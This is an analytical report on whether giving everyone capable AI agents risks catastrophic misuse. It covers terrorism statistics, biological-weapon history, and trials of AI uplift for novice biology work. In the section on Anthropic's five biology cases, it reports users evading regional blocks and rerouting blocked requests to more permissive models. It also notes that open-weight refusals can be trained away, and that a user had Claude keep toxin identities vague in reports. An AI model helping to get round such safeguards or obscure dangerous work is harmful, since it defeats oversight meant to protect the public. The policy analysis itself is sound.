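# Catastrophic misuse by individuals as a limit on giving everyone capable AI agents

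## The case for giving everyone a capable agent, and the objection

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a person, using software tools and accounts. If someone asks it to contest a bill or build a website, it reads the documents, writes the emails or code, checks the results and continues until the job is finished. Some people think everyone should have a capable agent, loyal to its user, to protect them from domination by states and companies. The main objection is that the same agents could help a few malicious people kill large numbers of people or wreck computer systems, and that stopping those few may require somebody to control everyone's agents.

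Every agent runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (its parameters, or "weights") that a developer set by training. A hosted model stays on the computers of its provider, the company that offers access to it. Each request passes through those computers, so the provider can watch for dangerous requests, refuse them, close an account or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer may have trained it to refuse certain requests, but as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), anyone can train the refusals away. Release is also hard to reverse. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* notes that a developer who makes the weights public loses many of the measures it could still take after launching a hosted model.

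### Two dangers under one word

Discussions of AI "misuse" cover two very different dangers. The first is that people who are weak today gain the means to do enormous harm. For example, AI might help a man with a grievance grow a pathogen, or help a small gang shut down a country's hospitals through their computers. This report calls that catastrophic misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI by a person or small group to cause mass deaths or comparable damage. The second is power concentration, in which a few people, companies or states gain control that others can no longer check. For example, a president might use AI to carry out orders that once needed soldiers' agreement. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists both among the main ways in which AI could lead to very bad outcomes.

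The remedies differ as much as the dangers do. A provider can train its model to refuse help with weapons, which is a real obstacle to a stranger with an account. It is a much smaller obstacle to the provider's chief executive, or to a government that takes the model over, because they can decide what the model refuses. An executive who wanted a version without refusals might still have to get it past colleagues and internal procedures. The remedies can also work against each other. A safeguard, meaning any measure meant to stop an agent from helping with catastrophic misuse, usually gives somebody a say over what other people's agents may do, which is what a person bent on domination would want.

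### Why spread agents widely

Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration* by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Whoever leads such an effort has to persuade those people that the work is at least acceptable, because soldiers can refuse to fire and clerks can leak documents. If AI systems do the work instead, this check weakens, and a small group could run a company, a ministry or even a coup with hardly anyone else's consent. 80,000 Hours also warns that a government that draws most of its revenue from a few AI companies has less incentive to keep its citizens healthy and content, since it no longer depends on their taxes.

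Wide distribution is meant to restore some of the balance. A citizen with a capable agent can find out what a new law does, contest an unfair decision, secure a phone against intrusion and organise with others who have agents too. 80,000 Hours counts this among the forces that could prevent extreme concentration of power. If companies keep competing for customers, it argues, ordinary people will get better and better models, which could even out differences in what people are able to do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that even if several great powers hold each other in check, each could still repress its own population, and that people would find it very hard to overthrow their government without powerful AI of their own.

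Some supporters go further and want people to own their agents outright. A provider can change the terms of an agent it hosts, so the agent may not reliably protect its user against that provider. Alexander describes the choice as between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". In July 2026, more than a hundred companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI.

Giving everyone an agent doesn't by itself make people equal. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at once, while a private person would run a handful. Companies also use some models they have not released. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, most citizens have AI advisers, but these are limited consumer versions. When people ask them about a merger between the firms that built them, the advisers argue persuasively for it. So wide distribution probably makes domination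 harder but not impossible. How much harder depends on how far the public's agents lag behind the best ones and whose interests they serve.

### The Dr. Evil question

OpenAI was founded partly on the hope that distributing AI widely would bring safety. Announcing itself as a non-profit laboratory on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and spread as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), which quoted the website a day later, gives the ending as "as is possible safely", but the text now on OpenAI's site does not include "safely".

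The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether OpenAI would empower him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk called it an excellent question that they had debated quite a bit. Altman answered, in a reply Alexander quotes in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that humanity already keeps its villains in check because most people are good and are collectively stronger. He said many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI vastly stronger than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

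Altman claimed in that answer both that a lone all-powerful AI in the wrong hands would be worse than many AIs in many hands, and that the good majority will contain the bad few. The first claim can be true while the second is false. The majority mostly does contain ordinary criminals, partly because a murderer can kill only a limited number of people before the police catch him. A contagious disease, however, spreads by itself while doctors are still working out what it is. Whether the majority can contain the few therefore depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a given advance helps attackers or defenders more. Altman assumed that it would favour defenders.

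Alexander replied six days after the launch with a parable. In it, some far-sighted people in 1920 fear that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb because uranium is scarce. They design a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it blows up the whole hemisphere. They post the instructions to every household in the world, which prevents any monopoly on atomic weapons, but within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

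The story fits malicious users well enough, but Alexander meant it mainly as a warning about careless builders. He doubted that anyone would be able to control a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, so he would have counted it as a victory if even "Dr. Evil" had usable control over one. His villain was "Dr. Amoral", who races to finish first without checking whether the AI will stay under control. The rival, "Dr. Good", tests for years. If Dr. Good publishes the designs before the tests are finished, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the AI on, so the most careless person in the world determines when it is first used. Alexander did see a benefit in openness if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because nobody could then exploit sole possession of it. But he thought the fear of monopoly was overdone, since governments tend to act against anyone who begins to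 rival them. He allowed that Dr. Evil would matter in one case, where AI becomes overwhelmingly strong in a short time and still does what its user wants. Present worries about catastrophic misuse are much closer to that case than to the rest of his essay, because they concern models that improve quickly and mostly follow instructions.

Both sides have since changed their positions. Alexander now calls himself neutral on open weights. He explains that he and other early critics did not yet know how much computing power would matter. They pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who got them to run a leading laboratory. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but is not equipped to build the next one.

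OpenAI changed its position sooner. Alexander's essay reached its founders within weeks, and Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become "less open" as AI drew nearer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once somebody had built it, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* dates Sutskever's email to 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had a motive for choosing this passage, but the shift in meaning is plain. One company could keep the model to itself and still promise that everyone will benefit from AI. Protection against domination requires more than that promise, because the company could withdraw the benefits.

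### When skill and malice meet

The computer scientist Bill Joy raised the worry about Dr. Evil before OpenAI existed, in an April 2000 essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In a passage that Amodei quotes, Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. He predicted "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals" and suggested that humanity give up whole areas of technology. Amodei considers that proposal too pessimistic but finds Joy's account of the danger surprisingly prescient.

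Joy's passage is largely about materials and facilities, while Amodei emphasizes skill, arguing that causing mass death takes both motive and ability, which one person seldom has. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, discipline, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may commit a school shooting but cannot make a virus. Exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years as the Unabomber, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Yet neither attacked with a contagious disease, because, Amodei argues, even they lacked the ability.

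A capable agent could change this without making anyone more malicious. Amodei imagines something like technical support over weeks or months, in which the agent explains a step, the user reports what went wrong, and the agent works out why. The loner would then have the virologist's ability without the virologist's reasons for restraint. If everyone had such help, someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe might no longer need the skill to do it alone.

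Amodei's case for a negative link between ability and the motive for mass murder rests on plausibility and a few famous names. He acknowledges that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but replies that if an attack is difficult, those who succeed will almost by definition be able people, whatever the link between ability and motive in the population at large. That is a fair reply, but for the same reason, a record of successful attacks cannot show that skilled people are less inclined to mass murder. His argument doesn't require a negative link, though. If both traits are rare and not positively correlated, few people will have both, and an agent that supplies the skill will still enlarge the group. A harder doubt, which Amodei also concedes, is whether violent people would want to use a weapon that takes months of patient work and may infect its maker. He thinks it would be reckless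 to rely on their reluctance.

### The objection, step by step

Amodei is nevertheless worried about the misuse of AI to seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about its misuse for destruction. He explains in a note that seizing power requires becoming strong enough to overcome everyone else, so the danger comes from those who are already powerful or closest to the technology. Destruction requires only a weapon that is much harder to defend against than to use, so the danger there comes from whoever is most numerous. His list of those who might seize power begins with the Chinese Communist Party but also includes democratic governments and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one. He also warns that overreacting to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

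With both fears in view, the objection to giving everyone a capable agent can take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass deaths or comparable damage.
2. Capable agents would give some of them the means, which they now lack.
3. Defences that leave agents alone, such as vaccines, secure software, limits on dangerous materials and the agents of well-meaning people, will not suffice.
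4. Only control over everyone's agents would then prevent catastrophe.
5. Such control is itself concentrated power.

If all five hold, wide distribution defeats its own purpose. Either it leads to a catastrophe, or the attempt to prevent one returns control of everyone's agents to a few. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument about dangerous technologies in general, which he calls the "vulnerable world hypothesis."

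The first two premises are matters of degree. A few would-be killers with slightly better odds of success call for a different response from thousands with a reliable method. The third depends on what counts as sufficient, since societies already live with some risk of mass murder and do not ban every tool that contributes to it.

The main difficulty is that "control" has to mean the same thing in the fourth and fifth premises. A ban on agents helping anyone make a pathogen is a kind of control, and it might be all that prevention requires. It would not by itself let anyone rule over others, as the power to read every conversation or switch off a political opponent's agent would. The argument succeeds only if the narrow kind of control is too weak to prevent catastrophe, or if it cannot stay narrow once somebody has it. Each premise therefore needs its own test, and these follow in turn,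 starting with how many people try to kill on a mass scale.

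## How many people try to kill on a mass scale

Between 2017 and 2021, extremists in the United States formed about forty plots a year to kill or injure four or more people. Far fewer people seem to want as many deaths as possible, and those who want everyone dead are so rare that nobody has a usable count of them. A capable agent might make the most difference to this last group, because killing everyone would take something like a contagious disease, which hardly anyone can make, while a gun is already enough to kill several people.

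### Attacks and plots

The Global Terrorism Database covers terrorist attacks around the world since 1970. From 2010 to 2019, it recorded roughly one attack a year for every 700,000 people in the world, and one for every three million in rich Western countries. Some groups committed attacks at much higher rates. The rate was about 60 attacks a year per million for Northern Irish nationalists, and in the low tens per million for British and American Muslims with radical views. It was below one per million for British Muslims as a whole, and below 0.1 per million for American opponents of abortion. These figures are rough because the group sizes often come from a single survey, and they are a poor guide to mass murder because most terrorist attacks kill nobody. Still, very few people commit violence, even among those who tell pollsters it is sometimes justified.

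START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders* (2023) gets closer to the motive because it includes plots that came to nothing. START is a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland. Its researchers keep a database called Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States (PIRUS), which they compile from court records, news reports and other public sources. They picked out every extremist who had intended to kill or injure four or more people, and for 1990 to 2021 they found 631 people in 439 plots. The plots ended as follows:

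| Outcome | Plots | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police stopped the plot before any harm | 295 | 67% |
| The attacker used a weapon or damaged property but hurt nobody | 43 | 10% |
| One to three people died or suffered injuries | 33 | 8% |
| Four or more casualties, but fewer than four deaths | 43 | 10% |
| Four or more deaths | 25 | 6% |

More than three quarters of the plots hurt nobody. There were about 20 plotters a year over the whole period, or one American in 15 million. The pace has risen twentyfold, from two plots a year in the early 1990s to forty a year in 2017–2021. Better records may explain some of that rise, since old local news stories are harder to find, but probably not all of it. PIRUS also leaves out people who kill for purely personal reasons, so the total number of would-be mass killers must be higher.

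The same database has a little evidence on Amodei's suggestion that ability and murderous intent seldom go together. About 43% of the mass-casualty offenders had no college education, compared with 51% of other violent extremists and 38% of non-violent ones. Nearly half were married, a larger share than in either of the other groups, and 21% had served in the military. Many of them were therefore neither isolated nor uneducated, but having some college education does not mean a person could grow a virus.

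### From several deaths to everyone's

PIRUS counts a plan to shoot four people the same as a plan to shoot four hundred. Altay, Baykal-Gürsoy and Hemmer (2020), in *Behavior Associations in Lone Actor Terrorists*, tried to separate attackers by aim, using a model of a game between an attacker and a defender. Among American lone attackers after September 2001, they classed 58 as "maximum damagers" and 37 as "symbolic attackers". If those labels match what the attackers wanted, the wish for maximum damage would be fairly common among lone attackers. But the classification is based on behavior at the scene, and a man who shoots into a crowd until the police arrive may want to kill as many people as he can that day without wanting to kill millions.

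The choice of weapon may be a better sign of intent to kill on a mass scale. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) describes START's updated database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots and attacks by ideologically motivated people outside governments. The database lists 593 events worldwide from 1990 to 2024. About 22% involved a biological agent, or fewer than four a year. Half of those involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. Only 284 events reached an attempted attack. Of those, 28 were biological, and every biological attempt since 2011 has used a toxin. The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people in total.

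Ideology and the type of actor seemed to matter most in whether somebody pursued a biological weapon between 1990 and 2016, according to *Outbreak* (McCann, 2024). McCann merged an earlier version of START's database, known as POICN, with records of people and groups who used other weapons, then used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic changed the odds of pursuing a biological weapon. Religiously motivated groups, especially Islamist ones, were significantly more likely to do so. A related study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *Islamic Extremism and CBRN Terrorism*, found that being an individual rather than a group was among the strongest predictors.

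The finding about individuals, which would be worrying if everyone had an agent, may partly reflect where researchers can get data. More than a third of the people in START's database of individual offenders operated in the United States, and Binder thinks this is mainly because American courts are open. Many other countries never publicly identify such offenders. A regression like McCann's also compares violent people only with one another, so it can help identify which of them are more likely to want a pathogen, but it can't estimate how many such people there are.

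The only evidence on people who want everyone dead comes from individual cases. *Going Viral* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022) mentions RISE, an environmentalist group in 1970s Chicago that sought biological weapons to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened people. Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, held a view even closer to wanting nobody alive. On 17 May 2025 he set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people and killing only himself. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes the attack to his belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. He and the man accused of supplying him with explosive chemicals met in online forums and bonded over a "shared belief that people shouldn't exist", according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*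 (2025). Bartkus had also asked an AI chat application about explosives, according to the criminal complaint described in Kyabram Free Press' *Man charged over US fertility clinic bombing*. Baumgartner (2025), writing for Lawfare, places the attack in a trend of violence inspired by nihilistic ideologies.

Bartkus is hard to classify. He attacked one building that stood for what he hated. Perhaps he only wanted to protest, or perhaps a bomb was the most he could manage. We can't tell from the attack what he would have done with a pathogen, and the same is true of most people in these databases. If a few people or groups per decade act on a wish for human extinction, that is far less than one case per billion people per year. That rate is a guess from a handful of cases, and it leaves out everyone who has the wish but never acts on it.

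### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo expected an apocalypse and came to regard mass killing as part of its mission. It had thousands of followers, including university-trained scientists, as well as its own laboratories and a fortune estimated at anywhere from several hundred million to more than a billion dollars. A former graduate student in virology ran its biological work. Between 1990 and 1995 its members tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but they are not known to have killed anyone that way. In 1992 the cult's leader took followers to Zaire, apparently to obtain Ebola, but he seems to have returned without it. Aum's sarin attacks on the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and the Tokyo subway in 1995 did much more harm, killing about twenty people and sending thousands to hospital.

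Ackerman and colleagues think that apocalyptic cults like Aum are probably more interested in sophisticated biological weapons than any other kind of terrorist. Aum's failure to make such a weapon is therefore good evidence that in the 1990s even a rich and determined group could not count on succeeding. But it is a single case, and Aum may have failed partly because it was isolated. Its scientists could hardly ask outside experts what was going wrong without risking the cult's secrecy, and Amodei fears that an agent would give this kind of help.

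One person with better training apparently did more harm with anthrax than the whole cult. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for many years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and in 2011 a National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The sender does not seem to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some notes warned of the anthrax, and Ackerman and colleagues think the aim was at least partly to spread fear and disrupt society.

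Aum wanted to kill on a huge scale but lacked the skill, while the anthrax mailer seems to have had much of the skill without wanting to kill on that scale. These cases fit Amodei's view, but two cases cannot establish it. Binder finds more generally that sophisticated biological work by people outside governments is extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders.

Cruder weapons need much less training. START's records of individual offenders include twelve who each killed at least five people with chemical, biological or similar agents. Together they killed 203 people. All twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. A shortage of experts therefore protects much better against epidemics than against poisoning.

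### How the rates could change

Serious biological plots are so rare that one group can greatly change the total. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 chemical, biological or similar events by a single group, nearly all that China reported in 35 years. Single groups also account for the worldwide peaks in such attacks: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State in 2014–2017.

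The rate of something that has never happened is even harder to estimate. Ackerman and colleagues know of no successful terrorist attack that used a contagious agent to cause mass casualties. If such attacks occur at random at a steady rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in 35 years is *e* to the power of −35*r*. At one attack every twelve years, that chance is about 5%. The record therefore makes frequent attacks unlikely, but we can't use it to tell whether the rate is one attack in fifty years or one in a thousand.

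The true number of plotters is higher than the recorded number because some plots go undetected. But some recorded plots were probably never very dangerous, since police sometimes arrest people whose plans depended heavily on an undercover agent. Many plotters give themselves away. Altay and colleagues cite research on lone attackers in North America and Europe, 86% of whom had shared ideas related to their attack with others, in speech or online. The same research found that police or members of the public prevented over 80% of lone attacks on American targets between 1999 and 2009. An AI agent could make plots harder to detect even if it persuaded nobody to become violent, because a plotter who can get advice from software has less need of a tutor or an accomplice who might talk to the police.

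Past rates also leave out people who never tried because they expected to fail. Binder found 32 plots involving chemical, biological or similar weapons that the plotters are known to have abandoned. In at least 12 of those cases, they went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder considers it possible, but not demonstrated, that others looked into such weapons and gave up before anyone noticed. If an agent made success look likely, some of these people might persist.

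Even if biological weapons were easier to make, though, not all violent people would want them, because they suit few violent aims. Ackerman and colleagues explain that a contagious disease would also infect a terrorist group's own supporters, and that the group could not control its spread. Groups fighting for territory or control of a government have strong reasons to avoid it. The Rajneeshee cult in Oregon, which used a biological agent in 1984, wanted only to keep people from voting in a local election. Attackers with a personal grudge or a delusion tend to target individuals, often by contaminating food or other products.

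Someone who wants to kill dozens of people and be seen doing it has little reason to spend months on a virus, even if they could make one, because simpler weapons are enough. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses the case of Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist who made an explosive through complex chemical syntheses, to argue that hands-on experience may be less of a barrier than people assume. But when Breivik attacked in July 2011, his bomb killed eight people and he then shot dead 69 more.

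Imitation could quickly increase the number of people who try. A first successful biological attack would show others that it can be done. Ackerman and colleagues quote an earlier warning that a failed public response would encourage further attacks by showing how well such attacks spread terror. They also suggest that decades from now some apocalyptic group may look back on COVID-19 as evidence of what a disease can do.

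The wish to kill everyone will probably remain very rare, and most terrorists will probably keep choosing guns and bombs. But among the few who want as many deaths as possible, the number who would try if it were easy could be several times the number who have tried so far, though there are no data to estimate how many times. The added danger depends on how much harm each of them could do, because even a tiny group matters if one member can kill millions.

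### Five biology cases at Anthropic

A provider can sometimes see work that never reaches the police or the newspapers. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which people had used its model Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic knew of no private company that had published such evidence before. The cases were:

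- A user sought help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that might make it spread better or evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked it. The platform's developer later sent such requests to more permissive models from other companies.
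- A researcher spent several weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on the stronger models kept the researcher to older, weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that they gave limited help, mostly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller used a strong model to draft a whole grant application in about an hour. It concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The explicit focus was on weakening the virus, and the safeguards let it through.
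- A researcher in a state-supported programme built an atlas of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones, with painkillers and antidepressants as the stated goal.
- Another researcher redesigned toxins under a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

All five users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's blocks on regions it does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts but says it does not claim the scientists intended harm.

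Outside experts read the cases very differently. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, for *The New York Times*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, who called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. As Gounder (2026) relays his reasoning in *Anthropic report*, the pathogens already circulate naturally and threaten public health, and armies study disease to protect their own troops. The researchers could have hidden from Anthropic because they worked for a secret programme, or because they were ambitious scientists who wanted the best tools available. To decide which is more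 likely, Koblentz would look at their publications, institutions and funding, and at other evidence of an active weapons programme in the country.

On the published evidence, Koblentz's caution is the better-founded reading, because outsiders can't check without the names of the institutions and countries, which Anthropic withheld. But an innocent-looking request also proves little. Anthropic points out that a competent weapons programme would present its work as ordinary science, and that the scientists might not know what it was for. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The person typing requests for such a programme may have no harmful intent to reveal, because the intent lies with the people who commission the research.

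None of the five users resembled the lone killer in Amodei's argument, so the cases are a reason to worry about states but don't add to the number of individuals known to want mass death. They also don't rule out such individuals among Anthropic's users, because the company chose the cases as notable examples. It also searched 30 days of activity, but only activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts there, most of them ordinary civilian science. Searching for murderous individuals would be harder because few would state their intent, and Anthropic thinks that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user.

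## What AI adds to a would-be biological attacker

Anyone who wants to make a biological weapon can already read textbooks, search the internet and watch laboratory videos. The danger from AI therefore depends on uplift, meaning how much better someone does at a task with AI than with those other sources. Uplift can sound alarming as a ratio even when the chance of success stays small. For example, raising a person's chance of success from 1% to 3% triples it, but 97 attempts in 100 still fail.

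Knowledge tests are the cheapest way to look for this kind of danger. Researchers ask a model specialist questions and compare its answers with those of human experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts average about 22% on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to its *System Card*, a safety report Anthropic released with the model in September 2026.

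As long as models did worse than experts, these tests helped to rule out danger. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because a novice still has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and do the physical work. Planning exercises go further by having people write a plan with a model's help, which specialists then grade. But only a laboratory trial can measure whether people can carry out a plan.

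### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

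Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety training and some general advice on using AI, so they had to find their own instructions and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

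| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. With numbers this small, one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order, so the result is not evidence that AI made people worse, and it is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for far more successes, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success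 divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability it helped at all was about 86%. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered, but the detailed records also suggest a benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. These results seem to fit a modest benefit best and would be very hard to reconcile with a tenfold one.

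Even modest help from AI could matter if it compounded across steps. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become more than five times as likely. The results here show little sign of that, since the estimated effect on completing the core tasks was a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One reason may be that the steps were not independent. Participants had to grow cells before attempting the virus, but even allowing for that, only 2% or 3% would have completed all three tasks if their chances at each had been otherwise unrelated. About 6% did, so success was probably concentrated in a few capable people. An average across novices may therefore be a poor guide to how much the most capable of them could achieve with AI.

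A real attacker would face obstacles the trial left out, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory, joining the steps and handling something dangerous. So the five successes without AI don't mean one undergraduate in fifteen could make a weapon. But the participants also faced restrictions an attacker might not. They could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and they had to stop after 156 hours, whereas Amodei imagines an attacker getting patient help for months.

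Many participants also made poor use of the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, even though that is the obvious way to ask what is wrong with a dish of cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR, thinks such trials could underestimate how much AI can help people who have had time to learn to use it.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

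People disagreed about why models that outscored virologists helped novices so little. Some blamed tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down and mostly comes from practice. If they are right, a better model would change little, because novices would still lack that practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND learned from the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

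They looked closely at DNA assembly, the only task at which the AI group did worse. Before doing any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them, which a computer can do entirely. In the original records, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 requested the right ones, but only 12 ended up with the right DNA, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work.

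However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. Of the 29 left who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did, so the success rate for the physical work could be as high as 41%, not 21%.

The recount attributes much of the failure to decisions on which the models had often given wrong advice, rather than to poor manual skill. Skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people who made workable choices failed. If all 60 participants had chosen well and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as did, with no improvement in manual skill. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose badly might also have failed at the bench for other reasons.

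Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The Active Site result is therefore probably out of date as an estimate of what AI adds, though only a new trial could show whether novices would succeed with the better advice.

Another group at SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people have always exaggerated this barrier, and that the term lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. By their estimate, people learn to handle basic instruments in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and spot common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest path to harm needs only the easier skills. As evidence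 that people can acquire these, they cite amateur laboratories and the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022.

Most of those graduates had teachers, so the number of degrees is weak evidence of what an isolated person could learn. The Active Site trial is better evidence, and it partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But only 12% of that group produced the virus, and it was a relatively simple one.

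Aum Shinrikyo's scientists presumably had the basic skills too, so they may have lacked the ability to diagnose failures, which Jia and colleagues agree takes years to acquire. This is the part of tacit knowledge that a good enough model could most easily replace, because words are enough to convey a diagnosis.

### Much larger gains at a desk

AI helped novices far more when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks from eight sets, some with up to 13 hours to finish. Participants had either several models from roughly the same period as those in the Active Site trial or only the internet.

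Novices' accuracy in the study by Zhang and colleagues rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The paper says novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The gain is still much larger than any in the laboratory trial, although novices with AI were still wrong most of the time.

Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for the experts and 5% for novices without AI. The comparison probably overstates the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them.

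Novices did no better with AI on a long virology task, scoring 53% with it and 58% without. Everyone who attempted the task had been given the paper describing its central technique, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped more if people had needed to find that paper themselves. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence. But if they are right about the effect of supplying the paper, AI helps people who don't know where to look more than it helps an attacker who already has a good guide.

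The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A test question states the problem and has a checked answer, whereas the people in the laboratory first had to work out what their problem was. When the models gave them misleading information about DNA, they often found out only after days of work, if at all. So a desk-based test can show that a model has given a novice access to expert knowledge, but not that the novice could tell that knowledge from the model's mistakes.

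### People with training

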